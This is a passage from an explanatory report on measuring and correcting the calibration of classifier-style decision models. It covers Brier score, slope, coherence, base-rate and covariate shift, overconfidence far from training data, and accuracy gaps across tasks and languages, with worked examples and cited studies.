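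Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. It lowers the score because a model whose confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones is more informative. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy, acc. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. In the example, reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070, resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924.

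| Confidence returned for the same 100 answers | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60, as in the example | 0.0070 | 0.0054 | 0.1940 | 0.588 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.573 |
| 0.80 and 0.65, the true shares | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.1870 | 0.559 |

The example model does slightly worse than one that returns 0.74 every time. Its confidence contains some information about which answers are right, but its miscalibration hurts performance more than that information helps. Correcting 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.65 would make it do better than the constant model without changing any answers.

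Another version of the Brier score covers all the options by adding up the squared error on each one, with a target of 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If technical support was the right team and came second in both of the tickets above, the answer with 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 scores 1.01, and the answer with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 scores 1.24. This version therefore rewards the model for putting more probability on the right option when that option comes second, which top-option ECE can't do.

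Log loss, the average log penalty, becomes infinite if even one right option gets a probability of exactly 0. That can easily happen when a service rounds to two decimals. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that Jev gave the right intent, out of 77 possible ones, a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of cases. Testers avoid the infinity by setting a minimum probability. Sharma and colleagues use 0.0001, which makes the penalty for such an answer 9.2. With that minimum, the zeros alone would add 0.57 to the log loss on Islam's messages. With a minimum of 0.005, they would add 0.33. Two published log losses for Jev are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same minimum.

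The calibration slope shows the direction of the error. A developer fits the line

ln(t / (1 − t)) = a + b · ln(q / (1 − q))

to the test results, where q is the probability the model returned, t is the true share and b is the slope. The expression on each side is the log-odds, which is 0 at a probability of 0.50 and grows without limit towards 1. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The 100 tickets in the first table give a slope of 0.43, because the model's two confidence values are more than twice as far apart in log-odds as the results justify.

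Islam reports that Rafe and Das got a slope of 1.63 when Jev coded their police crash reports. If a is close to zero, a returned probability of 0.80 corresponds to a true share of about 0.91. Their pooled calibration error was still only 0.023, which is possible if most of the answers were near 0 or 1, where even a large change in log-odds hardly changes the probability. At this slope, for example, 0.98 becomes 0.998. On Islam's own banking messages, confidence was instead too high, averaging 88.1% when accuracy was 79.5%.

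For a yes/no question, the slope is closely related to the temperature, because dividing the raw scores by T multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. Sharma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 0.66 to Jev's answers on ticket priority, which multiplies the gaps between its raw scores by 1.5.

### Ranking quality

A confidence threshold works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

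| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With Model B, a threshold of 0.60 accepts all 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones. But the company can't find that threshold from the scores alone, so it has to check some answers first. If it used 0.90 without checking, it would automate nothing.

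A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that a model's more confident answers are more often right. One example comes from TypedBench's ticket priority question, where the model has to apply a stated rule to choose one of five levels. Sharma and colleagues tested how well confidence ranked the answers by accepting the most confident ones first, then steadily more, and averaging the error rate along the way. One version of the open model Laya had an ECE only 1.3 times its noise floor, which is within the range of chance. But it got only about 38% of the tickets right, so accepting answers at random would have given an average error rate of about 0.62. Its actual average was 0.66, so its confidence was no help in picking out the better answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B, limited to the option letters, had an ECE 25 times its floor, yet its average error rate was 0.14, compared with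 about 0.33 for random selection.

Jev was underconfident on all the main ticket and phishing questions, and it had or tied for the lowest average error rate on each. A developer with labelled cases can correct scores like these fairly easily, because the scores already rank the answers well. No correction that keeps the ranking the same can help the version of Laya.

### Tests with a known true probability

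A tester can check the scores on ordinary tickets only as a group. A few researchers have written questions whose text determines the exact probability of each answer, so they can check each score individually. They first tried this on ordinary language models. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, for which GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on drawing red. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options regardless of their probabilities, while Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

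Jev did about as badly in a test with a fair die. Islam quotes the figures from an issue that a user posted on GitHub. In 400 trials of a choice question, Jev selected face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of them. The probability should have been about 17%, because a fair die lands on each face one time in six. The accuracy was within ordinary luck of that rate. Face 1 was probably also first on the list, so the order of the options may have contributed.

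Islam rightly calls this a stress test rather than a benchmark. It asks a single question 400 times, so it can't measure how common such errors are. But it shows that the probability returned for a choice question can be nearly five times too high when the evidence favours no option.

Porcedda's dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, is broader, with 92 problems of six types, from probabilities stated outright to conditional probabilities and repeated updating by Bayes' rule. Porcedda wrote most of the problems in several equivalent forms, such as prose, a table or a ratio, which gives 365 versions in total. One version describes 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and asks about the proposition that a randomly sampled object is a zor. The correct probability is 0.80.

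For each version, Porcedda asked Jev a yes/no question, a choice question with the options "False" and "True", and a rating question with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". To turn the rating into one probability, Porcedda gave the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and averaged them, weighted by Jev's probability for each level. Porcedda asked every question ten times, compared the average answer with the truth, and reported the overlap, which is 1 minus the distance between the two.

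| Question type | Average overlap with the truth | Average distance | Average difference between equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Rating | 0.886 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Choice | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.100 |

Jev's choice answers were poor. Its average error was only slightly below 0.25, which is what a model would get by always returning 0.50 if the true probabilities in the dataset were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The main problem was that Jev gave "True" a very high probability as soon as the true probability passed one half. SemIf, an open model that answers only choice questions, did worse, with an overlap of 0.629.

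Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", that a choice question leaves out. Suppose its hidden probabilities were 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain. Dropping "uncertain" and rescaling the other two would give 0.400 / 0.633 = 0.632 for true. A curve based on this idea, fitted to the rating answers, accounts for about 83% of the variation in the choice answers. Applying the curve in reverse to the choice answers raises their average overlap from 0.764 to 0.880.

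This correction may not work as well elsewhere, since Porcedda fitted and scored it on the same problems. Porcedda also reports an overlap of 0.931 for a version that keeps the uncertain part and returns a range, but the ranges average 0.29 wide and any true value inside one counts as a perfect match. Besides the hidden third answer, another possible explanation is that a choice question asks which option fits best. When an event has a probability of 0.80, "True" is clearly the better option, and a high score for it could reflect that judgement rather than the chance of the event.

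Sys1Cal-v1 also tests arithmetic, which models that answer in a single pass are bad at, so some of the distance from the truth may come from miscalculated probabilities rather than from a general tendency to overstate them. A support ticket doesn't contain a probability for the model to work out, so the average distances are a poor guide to how far off Jev would be on tickets. The difference between question types is more informative, because all three types used the same material. A developer who needs the probability of a single statement would do better to ask a yes/no question.

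### Whether the probabilities fit together

All of these tests require right answers or true probabilities, but some errors can be found without either. If a model gives a probability of 0.70 that a claim is supported and 0.60 that it isn't, at least one must be wrong, because the two have to sum to 1. Someone who used these probabilities as prices for two bets, one returning 1 if the claim is supported and the other returning 1 if it isn't, would spend 1.30 and get back 1 either way. Probabilities that avoid such contradictions are called coherent.

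In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this by comparing Jev with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 cases. Of these, 100 were about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 were about medical research. Each case had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked one question that required choosing among all three labels. They got Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its scores for the words "yes" and "no" and by having it write the probabilities as numbers.

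| 480 pairs of a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen, from word scores | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Sum off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev had the smallest average error. Qwen's written probabilities were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those errors were much larger. Qwen's two sets of results also err in opposite directions, so a comparison between a decision model and a language model depends heavily on how the tester extracts the language model's probabilities.

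Jev's 0.064 is about five times what Li and colleagues would expect from the small differences between repeated calls, and most of it arises because Jev's yes/no probabilities are consistently too high. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each case, so the probabilities from the three separate yes/no questions should sum to one and average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, which makes the average sum 1.14, and the sum was above one in 159 of the 160 cases. Li and colleagues could find this calibration error without knowing any of the right answers. They would have missed it if they had tested only the choice question, because Jev's choice probabilities always sum to one.

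For the same label, the probabilities from the choice question and the yes/no question differed by 0.091 on average. The difference was 0.096 after Li and colleagues rescaled the yes/no probabilities to sum to one, so the choice question doesn't simply rescale the yes/no answers. A threshold that works for one question type may therefore fail for the other, and TypeSafe advises developers not to use the same threshold for both.

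Sharma and colleagues found much better agreement on a simpler question, whether a customer is angry. When they also asked whether the customer was calm, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from one by only 0.015, and turning the question into a two-option choice changed none of its answers. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because Jev got the anger question right practically every time, and in the 160 cases it contradicted itself mostly when it was unsure. The sums were off by an average of 0.142 for statements with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and by only 0.018 for those near 0 or 1.

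Small changes in a question's meaning can affect accuracy more than negation does. On phishing emails, Jev's accuracy was 99% both for the original question and for whether the email was legitimate, but it fell to 76% for "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" An email that isn't phishing may arguably still be unsafe to treat as genuine, so part of the drop may be due to a stricter interpretation of the question rather than incoherent answers. That explanation doesn't apply to the English version of Laya, which answered the question about calm customers largely as if it were the question about angry ones and got only 19% right.

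Because these checks need no labels, a company could run them on its first tickets about home batteries, before anyone has established which team should handle those tickets. A contradiction would be a good reason to send a ticket to a person, but finding none is weak reassurance, since a model that gives 0.97 to the wrong team and 0.03 to the negation is still coherent. The checks are also least likely to flag Jev's most confident answers, which are the ones that software acts on without review.

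## Why calibration does not carry over to a different population

Calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases, so a developer can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one set of cases will be well calibrated on another. Even if a model gives the same messages the same scores as before, it can become overconfident because customers have started to send a different mix of messages.

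### A different mix of cases

Suppose the support company gets two types of message about money, and a model gives every message of either type a 0.70 probability of being a refund request. Type A messages are about a duplicate charge, and 90% of them are refund requests. Type B messages are about an unfamiliar line on a bill, and 50% of them are refund requests. The company tests the model on 500 messages of each type and finds 450 + 250 = 700 refund requests, or 70% of the total, which matches the model's scores exactly.

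Then the company repairs the fault behind most of the duplicate charges, and type A shrinks to 10% of the messages. The model still returns 0.70 for every message, but only 90 + 450 = 540 of the next 1,000 messages, or 54%, are refund requests. If the fault had got worse and type A had grown to 90%, then 86% of the messages would have been refund requests, and the same score would have been too low.

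In symbols, the share of "yes" cases among those with score s is

P(yes | s) = Σ_x P(x | s) · P(yes | x),

where x runs over the kinds of input that get that score. P(yes | x) is 0.90 for type A and 0.50 for type B, and the repair didn't change either number. It changed P(x | s), the mix.

A model that gave 0.90 to type A and 0.50 to type B would be calibrated at every mix of the two types. Both models have an ECE of zero on the original 1,000 messages, so the ECE can't show which one will stay calibrated when the mix changes. The Brier score can, because it is 0.21 for the model that always returns 0.70 and 0.17 for the one that separates the types. A poor Brier score with a low ECE is a reason to suspect that a model gives the same confidence to unlike cases, although the cases may also just be hard to predict.

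### A different base rate

The base rate is the share of all cases for which the answer is "yes". Suppose a model learned to detect phishing from emails, half of which were phishing, and its scores are calibrated at that base rate. At a company where only 5% of emails are phishing, an email that the model scores at 0.80 has about a 17% chance of being phishing.

The calculation is easiest with odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, and a base rate of 50% to odds of 1. Bayes' rule says that

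odds after reading the email = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such emails are among phishing emails than among legitimate ones. Here it is 4, because reading the email raised the odds of phishing from 1 to 4. If phishing and legitimate emails each look the same at the new company as in the training data, the ratio is still 4. But only 5% of the new company's emails are phishing, so the odds before reading are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds after reading of 4/19, about 0.21, and a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17.

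Suppose a model gives a score of 0.80 to 40% of phishing emails and 10% of legitimate ones. Among 500 phishing and 500 legitimate emails, 200 phishing emails and 50 legitimate ones get this score, so 80% of the emails with this score are phishing, which matches the score. Among 50 phishing and 950 legitimate emails, the same rates give 20 phishing emails and 95 legitimate ones, so only 20 of the 115 emails with this score, or 17%, are phishing.

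| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | True probability at 20% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A program with a threshold of 0.90 would act on emails scored at 0.95, and at a 5% base rate half of those would be legitimate. Scores based on very strong evidence stay much more accurate. The ranking of the emails stays the same, because the change multiplies all the odds by 1/19, which subtracts 2.94 from every score on the log-odds scale. Temperature scaling can't undo that, because it multiplies log-odds instead of adding to them.

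Changes in base rates can also make a model underconfident. In one of Roitman's worked examples, accuracy exceeds confidence after the label proportions change. Roitman considers this an example of a general pattern in which calibration deteriorates faster than accuracy.

### Inputs, base rates and meanings

Statisticians have names for these changes and for another, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct answers change.

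| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Covariate shift | The chance of "yes" for any given input | Fewer customers report duplicate charges |
| The base rate | Label shift or prevalence shift | What "yes" cases look like, and what "no" cases look like | Phishing falls from 50% of emails to 5% |
| What the label means, or how it relates to the input | Concept shift | Possibly the inputs | Disputed charges move from the billing team to a new fraud team |

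Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. Roitman mentions new spam patterns, evolving user intents and updated safety criteria. A new spam pattern could easily change both the wording of spam and the amount of it. According to Roitman, it is still an open question how quickly the calibration of a model like Jev deteriorates under each type of shift.

A company can often notice a change in its inputs by looking at the messages. A change in meaning is harder to notice because the messages may look the same, so the company can detect it only by labelling new cases. A developer can write the new rule about disputed charges into the question once someone has stated it. But if reviewers gradually become stricter about what counts as an angry customer, perhaps nobody will realise that the question needs editing.

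### Whether one model can be calibrated for everyone

Molas argues that Jev can't be calibrated for every customer because it gives the same email the same probability everywhere. Molas concludes that Jev may be calibrated for one company and not for another, even if both define spam in the same way, because they receive different distributions of email.

This conclusion needs another premise. If a model returned the true probability of spam given the text of each email, every email it scored 0.70 would have a 70% chance of being spam, so about 70% of those emails would be spam regardless of the mix of emails. In the formula above, every P(yes | x) would equal s, and the mix would drop out. Such a model would be calibrated for every company whose emails differ only in their mix, even without any data from those companies.

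The argument does hold for a model that gives the same score to emails with different chances of being spam, as in the example with types A and B. Every real model does this to some extent. Molas also cites a user's report that Jev gave a 0.92 probability that a fair coin would land heads. No shift explains that error, since the question contains the true probability.

This also holds if the same email has different chances of being spam at the two companies. A newsletter may be spam to staff who never asked for it and welcome at a company where most people subscribed. If the chance is 0.90 at one company and 0.50 at the other, a model that returns a single number must be off by at least 0.20 for one of them. The companies can reduce this problem by adding the missing facts to the state, such as a list of subscriptions, so that their inputs differ. The model must then use those facts properly,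 and the coin example suggests it may not.

"Can't be calibrated" is a sensible working assumption, though it is too strong as a principle. Developers can't know in advance how close Jev comes to the ideal model on their own question. Molas advises them to treat its outputs as scores that rank cases well, and to recalibrate them on a few hundred labelled examples.

### Tests with a shifted base rate

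Sharma and colleagues included a base-rate test in TypedBench. They drew new sets from 200 tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the customers in each set were angry, then asked each model whether the customer in each ticket was angry. They tested Jev, two versions of Laya, and Kev, a family of open decision models. A calibrated model's average probability of "yes" should match the share of angry customers in each set.

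| Model | Average probability at 20% / 50% / 80% angry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.23 / 0.50 / 0.77 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.74 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.72 | 99% / 99% / 99% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.65 | 97% / 99% / 99% |
| Laya, trained on typed decisions | 0.26 / 0.36 / 0.45 | 94% / 85% / 73% |
| Laya, English | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.36 | 92% / 77% / 60% |

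The average scores from Jev and the larger Kev models tracked the share of angry customers in the set, while those from both versions of Laya stayed too low as that share rose. Each model judges one ticket at a time, with no information about the rest of the set, so it could not have adapted to the mix. The averages imply that Jev gave angry customers about 0.95 and calm ones about 0.05, whatever the mix. The English version of Laya gave angry customers only about 0.43 and recognised roughly half of them, so its accuracy fell as their share grew.

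Companies that add up a model's probabilities to estimate totals can get the wrong total even when the model classifies most cases correctly. In the set of tickets with 20% angry customers, the smallest Kev model classified 97% of the tickets correctly, but the sum of its probabilities would have put the number of angry customers at nearly twice the true figure.

TypedBench's labels follow from the text, so a model that reads a ticket correctly can label it without the base rate. The likelihood ratio is effectively very large, as in the bottom row of the phishing table. The test therefore supports trusting accurate models when the base rate changes, provided the text determines the answer. It doesn't cover emails that could be either phishing or legitimate.

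*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) gives evidence from five public datasets, on subjects such as user intents and hate speech. The study resampled each dataset 200 times at each strength of shift, drawing the labels' shares at random. Under the strongest shift, where a few labels tend to make up most of the cases, Jev's ECE rose by 0.005 to 0.025 on average. Under a milder shift, it fell by 0.010 on one dataset. Jev's ECE varied much more between datasets. Under the milder shift, it was 0.009 on one set of user intents and 0.271 on hate speech.

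For Jev on these datasets, the choice of task mattered far more than the base rate. But an average over 200 random mixes can hide particular mixes that did much more harm. A developer who moves a yes/no question from a 50% base rate to a 5% one is making one specific change, which may be much more harmful than the average.

### Far from the training data

A model may have learned nothing useful about an unfamiliar case, such as the first ticket to report a smell of burning from a home battery. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts a car's steering angle from its position on the road. Many rules fit the recordings made on the road but disagree off it, where there are no recordings to show which rule is right. Training still produces one of these rules. Its predictions off the road, and its confidence in them,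 depend on assumptions built into the model rather than on evidence.

Henning also distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the input doesn't determine the outcome. We can't tell from a probability of 0.50 for the billing team alone whether such tickets go to billing half the time or the model hasn't learned where they go. The model may not even give an unfamiliar ticket a probability near 0.50.

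*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one class of neural networks, confidence can approach 1 as the input moves away from the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores grow linearly with α, so the confidence that softmax computes from them approaches 1.

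With two options and the constants left out, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. An input five times as far out has a lead of 5 and a confidence of 0.993, and one ten times as far out has a confidence of 0.99995, although nothing in the network's training data justifies the increase.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound. It also requires that no two options have scores with the same slope throughout the region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Even then, the result holds for almost every direction rather than all of them. Dividing the scores by a temperature doesn't help, because an input further out reaches the same confidence. Radial basis function networks behave differently because each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so far from those examples all the options end up about equally likely.

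Hein and colleagues checked the prediction on networks trained to recognise images. They scaled up random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor required was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the scaled images contained impossible pixel values. But after the researchers brought those values back into the valid range, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of the images with more than 95% confidence.

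Their results on real pictures are closer to the home battery problem. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of those objects. On photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong, its average confidence was still 0.80. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered that figure to 0.26. But after the same training, its average confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object. A battery ticket written in the usual style of a support request is probably more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than the house numbers.

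The theorem doesn't apply directly to decision models that read text, because the text of a ticket can't be multiplied by ten, and language models contain attention and normalisation steps that don't produce linear regions of this kind. Henning's more general point still applies: training ties confidence to evidence only where there are examples, and nothing forces confidence to fall elsewhere.

### Early measurements under shift

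*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large comparison of calibration under shift, using networks much smaller than today's decision models. For images, it covers 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 across all 80 distorted versions of the test set. The last column gives the upper quartile, the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

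| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as image distortion increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. They also tested a dataset of advertisement clicks, where they simulated shift by replacing some of the category codes with random ones. There, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median expected calibration error of 0.113, against 0.097 for the uncorrected network.

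Averaging ten networks worked best overall, though averaging five gave most of the improvement. In Henning's terms, the ten networks represent several of the rules that fit the recordings, and the average becomes less confident where the networks disagree. The method is of little use to customers of a hosted model like Jev, who can't retrain it.

### One model, several tasks

Developers who use a decision model for a new question change the population in several respects. Rafe and Das (2026) followed up their work on crash reports with a comparison across tasks, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. Earlier evaluations had each used their own prompts and option texts, so differences between their results could come from the wording or from the models. Rafe and Das gave eight versions of decision models from six families the same states,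 questions and option descriptions in the same order. They labelled the options of choice questions with neutral codes such as "o1", because a suggestive name like "billing" can sway some models more than others. They also tested four generative language models and several classifiers trained on each task's own labels.

The main tasks were decisions in simulated business workflows, requests to a virtual assistant with 150 possible intents, and four tasks from social science. Two other benchmarks covered banking queries and emotions in Reddit comments.

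| Task | Decisions | Options | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 2,000 | 2–5 | 73% | 0.033 |
| Requests to an assistant | 600 | 150 | 91% | 0.032 |
| Banking queries | 616 | 77 | 82% | 0.073 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 492 | 6 | 60% | 0.203 |
| Social science, four tasks pooled | 1,996 | 2–6 | 58% | 0.251 |

Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Jev was only 73% accurate on the workflow decisions and its confidence there was about right. But the labels for those decisions came from a teacher model, so the calibration error of 0.033 measures how well Jev's confidence predicts agreement with that teacher.

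In two of the social-science tasks, Jev had to predict whether a discussion between Wikipedia editors would turn into a personal attack and whether a participant held a position of power. It got 56% and 61% right, respectively. A classifier that Rafe and Das trained on labelled examples got only 59% on each, so the text probably contains little information about the answer. A calibrated model would therefore give a confidence not far above 0.50 nearly every time. Because confidence on a two-option question can't go below 0.50, there is hardly any room for underconfidence, and the calibration errors on these tasks must mostly be overconfidence.

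The emotion task in the social-science group shows how much accuracy can depend on where the labels come from. Each post was labelled with the emotion its author had indicated with a hashtag. The open model decider-2b, whose training data included posts from the same collection, reached 80%, while Jev managed 50%. On the Reddit comments, where several human raters had agreed on the emotion, the two models were about equally accurate, at 62% and 60%. Decider-2b's large lead on the hashtagged posts came from familiarity with that collection and its labels, not a better understanding of emotion. But the labels don't fully explain Jev's poor calibration, because its ECE was still 0.203 on the Reddit comments.

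Rafe and Das warn that a pooled figure such as 0.251 can make calibration look better than it is on any one task, because pooling averages tasks on which a model is overconfident with tasks on which it is underconfident. They also cite an earlier evaluation by Ibrahim and Zaki, who found a median ECE of 0.157 for Jev over their social-science tasks, which is smaller but still several times the figure for workflows.

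A change in the number of options alone can ruin calibration. The nine-billion-parameter Kev model has a built-in temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. Its documentation reports an ECE of 0.042 on data from outside its training domains. On the 150 intents, Rafe and Das measured an ECE of 0.377 with the built-in temperature and 0.051 with the temperature set to 1. Since the model was 85% accurate, the error at the built-in temperature must be mostly underconfidence.

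This happens because softmax includes every competing option in its denominator. The table shows the top option's confidence when its raw score leads every other by 8.

| Temperature | 4 options | 150 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

At the higher temperature, each competing option gets only about 3% as much probability as the top option. Three of them together get only about 9% as much, but 149 together get more than four times as much.

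Calibration can also fail to carry over within a single specialty. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 172 questions from Spain's entrance examination for specialist medical training, in Spanish and English, and on descriptions of individual patients. For each patient, Jev chose among 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the right one in 52 cases.

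| Jev's results | Exam questions, Spanish | Exam questions, English | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.659 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| ECE | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.174 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.90 or more | 98.5% | 98.5% | 84.6% |

Jev's confidence fell on the harder material, but not enough. With only 52 cases spread over ten bins, much of the ECE could be noise, so the average confidence is better evidence. That average implies about 34 right answers, with a standard deviation of at most 3.4, but Jev got 26. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance. The 84.6% figure is much less certain because it comes from 11 right answers out of 13.

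A hospital that had checked Jev on the exam questions would have had good reason to trust its rheumatology scores, but those scores would have misled it about these patients. Apart from the difference in difficulty, the exam questions have four or five options and an unambiguous answer, whereas many of the patients had rare diseases and the lists contained close alternatives. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

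The direction of the error can also change with the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was underconfident by 5 to 6 percentage points on the examination and overconfident by 7 on the patient cases. Microsoft's model was overconfident on both, by 7 points on the examination and 33 on the patient cases. The confidence of Clef, another decision model, stayed within 3 points of its accuracy on both, though it gave a confidence of 0.90 or more to only 5 of the 52 patient cases.

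A model can be overconfident on average and still have reliable scores at the top of its range. In *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which includes images, decision models were accurate and well calibrated on perception and reading. On abstract visual puzzles, where accuracy was close to chance, the ECE of Google's Gemma reached 0.52. Jev 1.14, a later version than the one in the other tests, was also overconfident on average on these puzzles, but its confidence mostly stayed below 0.90 when it was unsure. A program with a threshold of 0.90 would therefore have let through few of its mistakes, but lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have removed that protection.

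## Underrepresented groups and rare answers

Confidence scores can also mislead on kinds of cases that appeared only a few times in the training data. These may be cases from a rare group, such as the support company's Welsh tickets, or cases with a rare answer. For example, "safety" is a rare answer in any language because hardly any tickets belong with a safety team.

### Why training fits rare cases loosely

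Because training minimises an average penalty, a group's influence on the result depends on its size. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and the model's probabilities for it are off by 0.3. Under the Brier penalty, that error raises the group's average penalty by 0.3², or 0.09, but raises the overall average by only 0.0009. Reducing an error of 0.05 on the other 99% of the data to 0.04 would lower the overall average by about as much as eliminating the group's error, since 0.99 × (0.05² − 0.04²) is also about 0.0009.

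A model trained on few examples of a group may also learn the wrong probabilities for it. Suppose 70% of Welsh tickets of a certain kind are refund requests, and the training data contain ten such tickets. Anywhere from five to nine of them could easily be refund requests, so even a model that matches the refund rate in those ten exactly may learn a probability of 0.50 or 0.90. More examples would reduce this error.

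More examples don't help if the text lacks the cues needed to answer the question, so it helps to check whether they are there. In the crash-report study, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Jev found only 54% of the vehicle defects that human coders had marked. A larger language model found nearly all of them in the same reports, so the cues were there and Jev missed them. Even the best model did much worse at identifying vehicles travelling the wrong way, perhaps because the reports often lack the necessary detail.

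A model can also apply a pattern it learned from the majority to a minority that doesn't follow it. Suppose most customers who write "charged twice" want a refund, but business customers usually want a corrected invoice. If the data contain few business tickets, the model may give them the refund probability it learned from everyone else. Its confidence will be high, because the majority pattern is based on plenty of data. The company could include the account type in the state, or correct the scores for business customers separately.

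### How an average hides a group

In the earlier example where every ticket had a confidence of 0.90, the model was right on only 70% of the Welsh tickets, yet the ECE was zero. The ECE didn't reflect the problem because English tickets made up 95% of the total and the model was right on 91% of them.

In general, if a model is overconfident by d on a minority with share w, the error cancels out in the overall figure when the model is underconfident by only d·w / (1 − w) on the majority. In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about one percentage point. The smaller the group, the less underconfidence it takes to offset the error. If a group made up 1% of cases and the model was right about it only half the time, the overall figure would still be perfect if the model was right on 90.4% of the other cases.

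To rule this out, calibration has to hold within each group g:

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p.

Calibration within each group is easy to check for languages but harder for groups that nobody has recorded. A stricter standard called multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once.

### Twenty-five models in fourteen languages

Languages are convenient for studying underrepresented groups because testers can ask the same questions in each one, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to different questions. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of a public leaderboard's top 27 open models on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages. Their main comparison uses 1,880 English items and 23,746 versions of them in the other 13 languages.

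Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. On the English items, average confidence exceeded average accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the overconfidence in the other languages was absent in English.

Du and colleagues tested how this affects an automated system. For each model, they found the threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English, then applied the same threshold to the other languages.

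| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
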